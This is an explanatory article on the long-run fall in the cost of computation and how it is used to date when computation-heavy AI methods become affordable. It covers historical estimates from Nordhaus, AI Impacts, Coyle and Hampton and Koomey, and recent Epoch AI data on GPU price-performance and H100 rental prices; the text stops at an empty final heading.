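# The falling cost of computing and when computation-heavy AI methods become practical

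## What does it mean for computing to get cheaper, and how can that date an AI method?

The cost of computing is the money needed to carry out a given number of arithmetic operations by machine. It has fallen roughly exponentially since the first electronic computers of the 1940s. Many AI methods need enormous amounts of computation and comparatively little understanding of the problem. If such a method is too expensive today and computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, forecasters can calculate the year when somebody could afford to run it. AI Impacts (2017), a research group that studies the future of AI, noted that forecasters often use the price trend to estimate when hardware for an artificial mind might become cheap. Grace (2017), writing for the same group, observed that people who make AI predictions often assume hardware will keep getting cheaper at about its usual rate.

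### Operations, speed and price

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. The total work of training a model is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s.

Price-performance is the amount of computation a buyer gets for a dollar, and it can be measured in two ways. The first divides a machine's speed by its purchase price, giving FLOP/s per $. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses this measure, adjusted for inflation, for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The second counts the total operations a dollar pays for, giving FLOP per $. A forecaster needs the second measure because a method requires a total number of operations.

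Converting FLOP/s per dollar into total FLOP per dollar requires assumptions about how long the chip lasts and its utilisation, the share of its rated speed it delivers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) puts the H100, an Nvidia chip announced in 2022, at 22 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Suppose the chip works for four years at 40% utilisation. Four years is about 126 million seconds, so each dollar buys 22 billion × 126 million × 0.4, or roughly 10^18 FLOP. If working life and utilisation stay the same from one generation of chips to the next, both measures of price-performance grow at the same rate.

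The figure of 10^18 FLOP per dollar is rough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. That is nearly 90 billion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar under the same two assumptions. But the estimate includes only the price of the chip, and servers, electricity and buildings add to the cost, so 10^18 is a reasonable round number for today.

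### What Moore's law covers

Gordon Moore's claim was about chips, though people often use "Moore's law" as a name for the falling price of computation. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964 and extended it ten years.

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) tracked the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest to make. Putting more components on a chip at first lowers the cost of each one, because the same package holds more of them. Past some point, more of the chips come out defective and the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 components in 1965, found that it had roughly doubled every year, and projected 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling about every two years, which is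 the version most people now quote.

The 1965 article also contains a price forecast. Moore expected the manufacturing cost per component to fall tenfold by 1970, while the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component grew twentyfold, from 50 to about 1,000.

The price of computation depends not only on the number of components on a chip but also on clock speed, chip design, the precision of the numbers the chip handles and the seller's profit margin. Epoch AI examined 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, somewhat slower than the two-year doubling of Moore's law. Others use the term for a faster rate. A 1999 paper from the University of Arizona takes Moore's law to be a doubling every 18 months in the computing power available at a given price. A forecast that cites Moore's law without a number could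 therefore mean any of several rates.

### Converting one rate into another

If computation per dollar grows by a factor of g each year, it doubles every log 2 ÷ log g years (its doubling time) and grows tenfold every 1 ÷ log10 g years (its tenfold time). The tenfold time is always about 3.3 times the doubling time. The table converts four rates that researchers have measured over different periods and sets of hardware.

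| Growth in computation per dollar, per year | Same change as a yearly price cut | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 44% | 1.2 years | 4 years |
| 49% | 33% | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |
| 32% | 24% | 2.5 years | 8.2 years |
| 19% | 16% | 3.9 years | 13 years |

The first two columns are easy to confuse. If a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, price-performance doubles in 2.6 years. If the price of a fixed amount of computation falls by 30% each year, a dollar buys 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as much, and price-performance doubles in 1.9 years. After a decade, price-performance has grown 14-fold at the first rate and 35-fold at the second.

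This mix-up has happened in print. The title of *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024), an Epoch AI publication, gives a growth rate, and Epoch AI elsewhere describes leading chips as becoming 30% more cost-effective every year. Stanford HAI, crediting Epoch AI, instead reported that the cost of hardware with fixed performance falls by 30% annually. A thousandfold improvement would take about 26 years at the first rate and 19 at the second.

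Economists and some AI forecasters prefer continuous growth rates because they are convenient to add, but these rates are easy to misread as yearly percentage growth. A continuous rate of 0.281 per year means growth of 32% a year, not 28%, because the quantity is multiplied by e^0.281, or about 1.32, each year. The difference is large for fast-growing quantities. A continuous rate of 1.03 means growth of 180% a year.

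### Brute-force methods and the premise behind them

A brute-force method gets its results mainly from large amounts of search, simulation or training, with little built-in knowledge of the problem. Brute force is a matter of degree. A chess program that examines vast numbers of positions relies on it more than one that applies a grandmaster's rules of thumb, but people still had to design the search.

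In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for computation-heavy methods. He argued that over seventy years, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that rely on human knowledge by a large margin. His explanation is that researchers plan as though the available computation were constant, so building in human knowledge looks like the only way to improve. But over a period slightly longer than a typical project, the cost per unit of computation falls so far that search and learning overtake the methods built on human knowledge.

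Brute-force methods appeal to forecasters because the obstacle is a quantity of computation. A forecaster can extend the past trend in the cost of computing to estimate when that quantity will become affordable. There is no similar trend for ideas, so nobody can say when a missing one will turn up.

However, this reasoning assumes that the method would work if somebody ran it, and the price trend has no bearing on that. Sutton's account of speech recognition and other fields gives two conditions for success: massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". A forecaster can use the price trend to date only the first. In the board game Go, Sutton credits the eventual success to search at scale together with learning by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. A forecaster who considered only the cost of search would have estimated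 a date for a different program from the one that succeeded. The reasoning also assumes that we know how many operations the method needs. Any estimate is a guess until someone has made the method work at some scale, and even then it depends on a theory of how the need grows with the difficulty of the task.

### The waiting time

Grant the premise, and the date follows in three steps. A dollar buys some number of operations today, and after t years it buys that number multiplied by 10^(t ÷ tenfold time). Multiplying by the budget gives the operations the sponsor can afford in year t. Setting this equal to the operations the method needs, and solving for t, gives:

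**wait = tenfold time × log10(operations needed ÷ (budget × operations per dollar today))**

The fraction inside the logarithm is the gap, the factor by which the method's computing needs exceed what is affordable. If it is 1 or less, the method is already affordable.

Take a method that needs 10^30 FLOP and a sponsor with $1 billion. At 10^18 FLOP per dollar the money buys 10^27 FLOP, so the gap is 1,000. (Running the method today would cost a trillion dollars.) The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the wait is three tenfold times:

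- 12 years if the tenfold time is 4 years
- 17 years if it is 5.8
- 25 years if it is 8.2
- 39 years if it is 13

These dates range from 2038 to 2065, counted from the end of 2026. The method, budget and starting price are the same for all of them.

The date depends on the logarithm of the requirement, the budget and today's price, so a tenfold error in any one of them moves the date by only one tenfold time. The two estimates of today's price above differ by a factor of about four, which moves the date by 0.6 of a tenfold time, or between two and a half and eight years. An error in the tenfold time itself grows with the gap, so being off by one year moves the date by one year if the gap is a factor of ten and by six years if it is a factor of a million.

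The result of a run can also arrive years after the run becomes affordable. The figure of 10^18 FLOP per dollar spreads the price of a chip over four years of work, so a sponsor who buys a billion dollars' worth of chips on the first affordable day, and uses them only for this run, gets the result four years later. Waiting a little longer and buying better chips might be quicker.

*The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, the Arizona paper by Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, considers when to start a job that would take N months on today's machine, given a fixed budget and computing speed that doubles every 18 months. Anyone who waits s months before buying a computer finishes after s + N × 2^(−s/18) months. The paper is partly a joke, but the calculus is sound. A job should start now if it would take less than 26 months, and otherwise wait until a new machine could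 do it in 26 months, the time in which computing power grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). For a 41-month job, the best plan is to wait about a year and then compute for 26 months, which finishes about three months sooner than starting immediately. The best wait is 26 × ln(N ÷ 26) months. Like the formula above, this is a constant set by the rate of progress, multiplied by the logarithm of a gap.

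Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, applied the same trade-off to AI. If price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, a developer who buys hardware for a training run with a fixed deadline should train for no more than about 3.6 years. When they also accounted for rising budgets and improving algorithms, the limit fell to six and a half months.

### When budgets and algorithms improve as well

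The budget in the formula need not stay at $1 billion, and the method need not go on requiring 10^30 operations. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same result with fewer operations, shrinks the requirement. What counts is then effective compute: physical computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Since dollars, operations per dollar and algorithmic gains multiply together, their logarithms add. With each growth rate in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, the formula becomes:

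**wait = log10(gap) ÷ (hardware rate + spending rate + algorithmic rate)**

Sevilla and colleagues added the three rates this way. Based on their 2022 figures, the combined rate produces a tenfold change in about 1.2 years, compared with 8.2 years for hardware alone.

More recent rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), which has chip performance per dollar growing 1.49× a year and the cost of frontier training runs growing 3.5× a year. For algorithms, Epoch AI has used 3× a year, with a range of 2× to 6×. Here is the same thousandfold gap at those rates:

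| What improves | Wait | Cost of the run by then |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 17 years | $1 billion |
| Hardware and algorithms | 4.6 years | $1 billion |
| Hardware and spending | 4.2 years | $190 billion |
| All three | 2.5 years | $23 billion |

As the last column shows, a wait of 4.2 years assumes that somebody will spend $190 billion on a single run. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts total compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at close to $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Such sums are therefore conceivable within a few years, but they cannot keep growing for long. At 3.5× a year, $1 billion becomes more than a quintillion dollars in 17 years. Rising spending can therefore close a gap of a thousand quickly but helps little with a gap of 10^15.

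The example's requirement of 10^30 FLOP can be decades away on some assumptions and close on others. The hardware-only dates assume that the sponsor can spend only a billion dollars. Epoch AI judged that a network of US data centres could have enough power by 2030 for training runs of between 2 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^30 FLOP. The top of that range exceeds the requirement, eight years before the earliest of the hardware-only dates.

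The algorithmic rate needs more care, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from neural networks, and the recent evidence mostly from language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2× to 6× a year, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about 6×. Each of these gains also began as someone's better idea, so a forecast that counts on them depends on human insight, which it was supposed to do without.

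The gains are also uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that training language models became about 3,360× more efficient over roughly a decade. The change from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for a factor of 352 at 2023 scale. A better balance between model size and training data adds a further factor of 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale account for a factor of only 2.6, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts to a continuous rate of about 9% a year.

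There is no obvious reason to expect a brute-force method other than a large language model to improve 3× a year. If it improves at 9% a year instead, the figure in the second row of the table rises from 4.6 years to about 14, much closer to the 17 years it would take with hardware improvements alone.

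## How fast has the cost of computing fallen since 1900?

The longest record for estimating the tenfold time in the waiting-time formula comes from William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) uses prices and speeds for 253 devices, from adding machines to the personal computers of 2006, to calculate what the same amount of arithmetic cost on each. Compared with hand calculation, performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, and nearly all of the gain came after the Second World War.

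### A clerk as the unit of measurement

Nordhaus rated each device by how many times faster it calculates than a person working by hand, whose speed he set at 1. That person takes roughly seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. In one early comparison, from a 1909 booklet by the adding-machine maker Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with the machine.

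No single task suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus changed the task as machines improved and linked the results into one index. Up to about 1944, the index uses addition time, since virtually all commercial machines only did addition. For the computers of the next three decades, it uses formulas that combine calculation speed with features such as memory. After that, it uses benchmarks, standard sets of programs timed on each machine.

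Linking measures this way could let errors build up over a trillionfold change. To check for this, Nordhaus had a colleague run 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions on a Dell personal computer. On this simple arithmetic alone, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person. The linked index gave a similar figure, 410 billion.

Nordhaus converted speed into cost by spreading each machine's price over its working life, assuming 2,000 hours of use a year, and adding running costs. A million seconds (about 278 hours) of calculation by a person cost $458 in 2006 dollars. The typical device of 1900–1939 did the same work for $92, and the typical device of the 1960s did it for about 3 cents. By 2000–2006 the cost had fallen to about one seven-billionth of a dollar.

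The range from 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion is wide mainly because it covers different measures. In the article's detailed results, speed alone rose 2 trillion-fold, calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar 7 trillion-fold, and calculations per hour of wages 73 trillion-fold. The per-dollar figure is the one to use for forecasts based on a dollar budget. All three figures start from hand calculation, which Nordhaus dates to 1850. In an earlier working paper, *The Progress of Computing*, Nordhaus (2001) estimated the gain since 1900 at 1 trillion-fold to 5 trillion-fold.

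### The break around the Second World War

Before World War II, productivity in computing grew only about 3% a year, much like the rest of the economy. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. Growth sped up with the arrival of relays, vacuum tubes and the stored program. The break in the trend most likely came in 1944, though the years on either side are also consistent with the data.

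The early data are poor. Nordhaus found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ by a factor of three. The pre-war growth rate is therefore uncertain, but a threefold error could not produce a break this large.

The 2001 working paper put average growth in computer power at 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, which means a tenfold increase every 5.3 years. The March 2002 revision, Nordhaus (2002), lowered the rate to close to 50%. The 2007 article gives 45% a year since 1945, but that rate is continuously compounded and equals about 57% compounded annually. All three versions therefore imply a tenfold increase every 5 to 6 years.

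That average conceals large swings. The 2007 article estimates a separate rate for each decade, which converts as follows:

| Period | Growth in computation per dollar, per year | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 5.1 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 5.4 years |
| 1965–1975 | 44% | 6.3 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 10.7 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 3.1 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 3.8 years |

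A forecaster in 1985 who extended the rate of the previous ten years would have predicted a ninefold gain by 1995. The actual gain was about 1,700-fold. Nordhaus could not determine what caused the earlier slowdown, but the fact that it was temporary is a reason to be careful about assuming that the more recent slowdown, described below, will last.

### Why official price indices showed less

Official US statistics show a much smaller fall. According to Nordhaus's 2002 revision, the government's price index for computers and related equipment fell 12% a year between 1970 and 2002, while the cost per operation fell 35% a year (neither figure is adjusted for inflation). Over 32 years, a 12% annual fall makes computers 60 times cheaper, while a 35% annual fall makes computation nearly a million times cheaper.

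Part of the gap comes from coverage, because the official index includes printers, terminals and storage devices, whose prices fell more slowly. The method also matters. Government statisticians use "hedonic" indices, which estimate how much buyers pay for each feature of a product, such as memory or disk size, and adjust the price when the features improve. Nordhaus objected that these features are inputs to performance, and that if their prices are a poor guide to how much performance they add, the index will miss some of the improvement. The official indices contained no direct measure of performance.

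Computers also took on many functions besides computation. In late 2005, a Dell machine that sold for $809 contained a processor priced at $218, and the rest of the money paid for disk drives, ports, software, assembly and other costs. A price index for the whole machine reasonably includes all of these, but a cheaper DVD drive doesn't make a brute-force method more affordable.

### AI Impacts and the slowdown of the 2010s

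AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) brought together four attempts to measure the long-run trend, including Nordhaus's. It concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every 4 years over the previous quarter century. Since the 1940s, it had grown tenfold about every 5 years when measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), an older gauge of processor speed, and every 7.7 years when measured in FLOP/s.

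The agreement on 5 years is weaker evidence than it looks, because Nordhaus and another of the four sources, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, drew on the same dataset by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who used it to forecast human-level machines. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's estimate of 5.6 years for MIPS is better support because they used a different dataset. They also produced the 7.7-year figure, with a margin of error from 6.5 to 9.2 years. The fourth source, a Wikipedia table, implied that the price of a FLOP/s fell tenfold about every 4 years, but it had only two entries from before 1990, and its price for 2015 was less than a tenth of the lowest price AI Impacts could find.

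A later update to the same page added a much slower recent rate, tenfold every 10 to 16 years, from AI Impacts' 2017 investigation of GPUs, then the cheapest source of computation. The first dataset compared manufacturers' theoretical peak speeds with launch prices. The second used archived lists from Passmark, a company that publishes benchmark results, to track the price-performance of a machine near the top of the value-for-money ranking each year. This doubled every 3.7 years, or grew tenfold every 12 years.

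Both series cover roughly 2011 to 2017, and neither slowed during that time. Any slowdown either happened before the data began or reflects a change in what people were measuring.

Grace (2017) explained why short-run changes of this kind are hard to see. A chart covering ten or fifteen orders of magnitude shows a clear trend even if each point is accurate only to within three orders of magnitude, but over a few years the same errors can hide the trend. If price-performance grows tenfold every 4 years, it grows about 32-fold in six years. If it grows tenfold every 12 years, it grows about threefold in the same period. These forecasts differ by only one order of magnitude, so errors of three orders of magnitude could hide the difference.

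Cleaning up the data can leave some errors in place. Grace found conflicting prices and speeds throughout the sources, and AI Impacts described running calculations, getting unbelievable results and looking for the mistake. They acknowledged that this tends to miss errors that produce believable results. The 2017 prices also often looked much lower than past trends would have predicted, despite the slower progress. Grace suggested that the conversions between measures could be wrong, or that the older series may have missed a period of faster growth. Given these problems with the data, her conclusion that the trend looked slower was necessarily tentative.

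### Was the turning point 2005 or 2015?

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. They matched benchmark scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers and servers, with the chips' prices, and estimated a separate trend for each of three periods. Averaged over four benchmarks, the time for the cost of computing to fall tenfold was 5 years at the 2000–2005 rate, 11 years at the 2005–2015 rate and 71 years at the 2015–2022 rate.

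The last figure is only a rough guide. On one of the four benchmarks, which measures how quickly a machine finishes a single floating-point task, computation became more expensive after 2015. At the rates shown by the other three, the cost would take 20, 24 and 42 years to fall tenfold. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work, and that shortages during the pandemic may have raised it further.

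Figures for CPUs alone would understate progress, because much of the heaviest computing has moved to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton's figures show GPUs improving faster than CPUs, with a tenfold time of 7 years before 2015 and 12 years after. Combining the two requires knowing how much of the work each does. Nobody had that data, so Coyle and Hampton tried several assumptions. If GPUs did 1% of the work in 2006 and their share grew 10% a year, the combined tenfold time after 2015 is 54 years. If their share grew 30% a year, it is 12 years. Shares based on the world's top 500 supercomputers give 17 years.

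Cloud computing lets customers rent machines over the internet. Adjusted for performance, the UK price of two popular Amazon cloud services fell fastest around late 2013, when a competitor entered the market, and has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. The fast drop probably had more to do with competition than with better chips, so it is a poor basis for estimating a long-run hardware trend.

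Coyle and Hampton conclude that the decline in costs did not slow until the mid-2010s, but their own estimates suggest that it slowed earlier. The rate of decline for CPUs more than halved after 2005, and the change was statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. Even when GPUs are included in proportion to their share in supercomputers, the time needed for a tenfold fall in cost rose from 5 years to 10 and then to 17. Growth in throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, did hold up until about 2015, but throughput does not take price into account.

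The dating also depends on the method, which allowed the trend to change only in 2005 and 2015, years chosen in advance, and so could not have identified 2010 as the turning point. The journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), says the decline has slowed since 2010. The safest reading is that progress in price-performance slowed in stages after 2005, with no single well-established date.

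### Why the studies disagree

Studies can differ enormously even for the same years. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, as reported by AI Impacts, show MIPS per dollar growing about 3,000-fold between 2000 and 2014, while Coyle and Hampton's average CPU rates imply about a 60-fold gain over the same period. Both studies used CPUs, so the type of chip cannot explain the gap.

The benchmark is a more likely cause. MIPS counts instructions, and instructions differ in how much useful work they do. Nordhaus compared using it to judging an engine by its revolutions per minute. Better benchmarks also give different results. Nordhaus found that two sets of tests on the same 30 personal computers gave almost perfectly correlated scores, yet one showed performance per dollar growing at 38% a year and the other at 24%. In Coyle and Hampton's data for 2000–2005, the tenfold time for integer work is 4 years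 if the benchmark measures throughput and 9 years if it measures the time to finish one task. Throughput is usually more relevant to a brute-force method if the work can be split into many parts.

The measured fall in cost also depends on which machines are compared. Coyle and Hampton's benchmark results come mostly from high-end servers, while AI Impacts looked for the cheapest computation on sale. Nordhaus left supercomputers out of the main series. IBM's Blue Horizon, listed at $50 million in 2002, cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. A series that switches between types of machine can therefore show a jump that no buyer of either type experienced.

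Adjusting for inflation matters less over short periods. In an example from Nordhaus's 2002 revision, the price of computation falls 32% a year while other prices rise 6%. At those rates, the price of computation takes 6 years to fall tenfold in ordinary dollars and 5.2 years after adjusting for inflation. The adjustment matters more over a century and a half, as the tenfold gap between the gain per dollar and the gain per hour of wages shows.

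List prices may differ from what buyers actually pay. AI Impacts used launch prices in one series and prices at the time of each archived page in the other. Both suggested that the price of computing was falling tenfold in around 12 years, so the choice of list price probably did not create the slowdown. However, AI Impacts also found that cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other ways of obtaining computation in 2015, and that its price then roughly halved in two and a half years. A provider with a margin that large can cut its prices without any improvement in hardware.

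### Energy per operation and the end of Dennard scaling

Energy use provides a check that does not depend on prices. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) divided the number of computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. At that rate, efficiency grows tenfold every 5.2 years, almost the same as Nordhaus's figure for cost. The two results are not fully independent, because Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus, but they added measurements of power use.

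The improvement began well before the microchip. In the vacuum-tube era, from 1946 to 1958, energy efficiency doubled every 1.35 years. Tubes failed more often when they ran hot, so designers had reason to reduce power. The smaller tubes and lower currents that made machines faster also saved energy. Transistors improved mainly by shrinking, because a smaller transistor costs less, switches faster and uses less power.

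Dennard scaling is the pattern in which the power each transistor used fell in proportion to its area as transistors shrank, so a chip of a given size could hold twice as many transistors without using more power. This ended in the early 2000s. Koomey dates the end to around 2000, and Coyle and Hampton date it to around 2004. Transistors continued to shrink, but their power use no longer fell in proportion to their area, and chips became harder to cool.

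When manufacturers could no longer raise clock speeds as they had before, they put several processing units, called cores, on each chip. Extra cores increase throughput but do little for a program that must carry out its steps one after another, so the two kinds of benchmark diverged after 2005. Training a neural network involves a lot of arithmetic that can run in parallel, so the change hurt AI less than it hurt many other uses.

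Koomey later re-examined the 2011 data and reported in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. New figures from the chipmaker AMD for 2008 to 2016 followed almost exactly the same trend. At that rate, efficiency improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at a doubling time of 1.57 years. This slowdown makes it less likely that the one in price-performance is just an accident of price data, although electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so efficiency and price-performance need not slow by the same amount.

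The main estimates, expressed as tenfold times, are:

| Period | Measure | Tenfold time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–2001 | Standard operations per $ | 5.3 years | Nordhaus |
| Since the 1940s | MIPS per $ | 5 years | AI Impacts |
| Since the 1940s | FLOP/s per $ | 7.7 years | AI Impacts |
| About 1990–2015 | MIPS or FLOP/s per $ | 4 years | AI Impacts |
| About 2011–2017 | GPU performance per $ | 10–16 years | AI Impacts |
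| 2005–2015 | CPU benchmarks per $ | 11 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs and GPUs combined, per $ | 12–54 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 1946–2009 | Computations per kilowatt-hour | 5.2 years | Koomey and colleagues |
| 2000–2016 | Computations per kilowatt-hour | 8.6 years | Koomey |

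## How fast are AI chips getting cheaper, and why did it cost more to rent them in 2026?

Most heavy AI computing now runs on GPUs and similar chips, so their price-performance matters more to an AI forecast than that of CPUs. For the years before the current boom, the best estimate comes from Epoch AI's list of 470 GPUs, which Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu compiled in 2022. They estimated that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72.

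The price-performance of GPUs used for machine learning seemed to improve faster, doubling every 2.07 years, but only 26 models on the list qualified, and the interval ran from 1.54 to 3.13 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that some of the difference arose because laboratories with growing budgets switched from middling GPUs to the best ones, which would make the price-performance of the chips they use rise faster than the technology improves. The top GPUs of each month improved more slowly than the list as a whole, doubling every 2.95 years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of about 2.5 years and considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

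Nvidia's Jensen Huang has described a much faster pace, known as Huang's law, in which GPU performance improves 25-fold every five years. At Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's rate, performance per dollar improves fourfold in five years.

### What buyers got for their money from 2023 to 2025

A list of models gives a GPU that hardly anyone bought the same weight as a bestseller. Epoch AI has since published a measure that avoids this by dividing the total rated performance of all the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars. The data cover 24 chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

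On this measure, price-performance grew 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, it doubles every 1.7 years. This growth is well above Epoch AI's earlier figure of 30% a year, a gain in price-performance that some publications reported as a price cut.

Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024. Then Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips, the successors to the Hopper generation that includes the H100, and performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year. Blackwell chips accounted for 20% of the tracked spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later.

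Nearly all of that jump comes from buyers switching to better chips. Epoch AI assigns most chips the same price in every quarter, so the average barely changes otherwise. The main exception is the H100, which it prices at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. The average rose less than 3% in the last quarter of 2025, when the switch to Blackwell was mostly complete.

The 49% figure so far depends on one change of chip generation, and a different three-year window could give quite a different rate. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40% a year. A longer comparison offers some support for the 49% figure. The GB300, a Blackwell chip that went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is 37 times the performance per dollar in nine years, or 49% a year. Two chips are too few to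 establish a trend, but the match suggests that the jump after mid-2024 made up for the flat period before it rather than starting a period of faster improvement.

Epoch AI also measures prices differently for different chips. For Nvidia's chips, it uses what customers pay, including Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres, so for those it uses what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Some of that advantage may come from the design, but some of it exists only because the TPU's price doesn't include a profit for Google.

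Better technology lowers the cost of producing a chip, but its market price also depends on supply and demand, which mattered a great deal in 2026.

### Precision, memory and other things a peak speed leaves out

Both Epoch AI studies rely on the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, and chipmakers have raised those speeds partly by using less precise arithmetic. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit number, and the circuits that multiply it take less space on the chip. Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, and in 2017 it added tensor cores, units that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. Its 2024 generation of chips handles 4-bit numbers.

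In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured speed separately at each level of arithmetic precision for chips released from the mid-2000s through 2025. Peak speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic, every 1.67 years for 32-bit, and every 2.05 to 3.79 years for 64-bit, which some scientific computing needs. Brute-force methods that need high precision therefore become affordable more slowly than those that can use the low-precision arithmetic of neural networks.

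Earlier evidence on whether price-performance improves faster at 16 bits than at 32 was mixed. A 2019 AI Impacts analysis found that it doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits and every 1.8 years for the fastest kind of 16-bit operation. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu put little trust in the 1.8-year figure, which came from nine data points, and found no significant difference between the precisions in their own data. But only 91 of their GPUs had both a price and a 16-bit speed, and Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that earlier studies grouped tensor operations wrongly or missed them.

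The gains from using shorter numbers are running out. Going from 16 bits to 4 takes two halvings, which leaves little room for more. Huang's law compares 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. Epoch AI's sales-weighted measure corrects for this by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. This correction is sensible, but a job that needs 16-bit numbers still gains nothing from a chip that is faster only at 4 bits.

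The release price of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs also rose, doubling about every five years. If the price and 16-bit performance trends apply to the same chips, 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled about every two years, a rate between Epoch AI's two estimates.

Memory on data-centre GPUs improved much more slowly than arithmetic. Its capacity and bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the memory and the processor, doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. Over a decade, these trends would make 16-bit arithmetic 127 times faster but bandwidth only about 8 times faster. After allowing for higher prices, bandwidth per dollar would double only about once a decade and take more than 30 years to grow tenfold. Methods that fetch a lot of data and do little arithmetic on it would get cheaper at closer to that pace, far slower than any of the hardware rates used in the waiting-time examples.

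Real programs also fall short of peak speed because processors wait for data, other chips or badly written software. Bandwidth has lagged far behind arithmetic speed, so programmers have to keep finding ways to reuse data just to hold utilisation steady.

Electricity costs little compared with renting an AI chip, even counting the power for cooling and the rest of the server. An H100 alone draws up to 700 watts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The power consumption of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled only about every 15 years, so their performance per watt grew faster than their performance per dollar.

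### What a dollar buys on an H100

The H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP every second, or 3.8 × 10^22 FLOP over three years (about 95 million seconds). Dividing by Epoch AI's 2025 price of $26,000 gives about 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, counting only the price of the chip.

A renter gets much less computation per dollar. The same chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of completed rentals at specialised AI cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour on October 16, 2026. At that price, a dollar buys about 5 × 10^17 FLOP.

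Renting for three years at $2.74 an hour would cost $72,000, nearly three times the price of the chip. The difference pays for the rest of the server, the network, the building, the electricity, the hours when nobody rents the chip and the provider's profit. The round figure of 10^18 FLOP per dollar from the waiting-time examples lies between the two results. Using the rental figure instead would delay the date in each example by about a third of the time it takes computing to become ten times cheaper.

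### Rents in 2026

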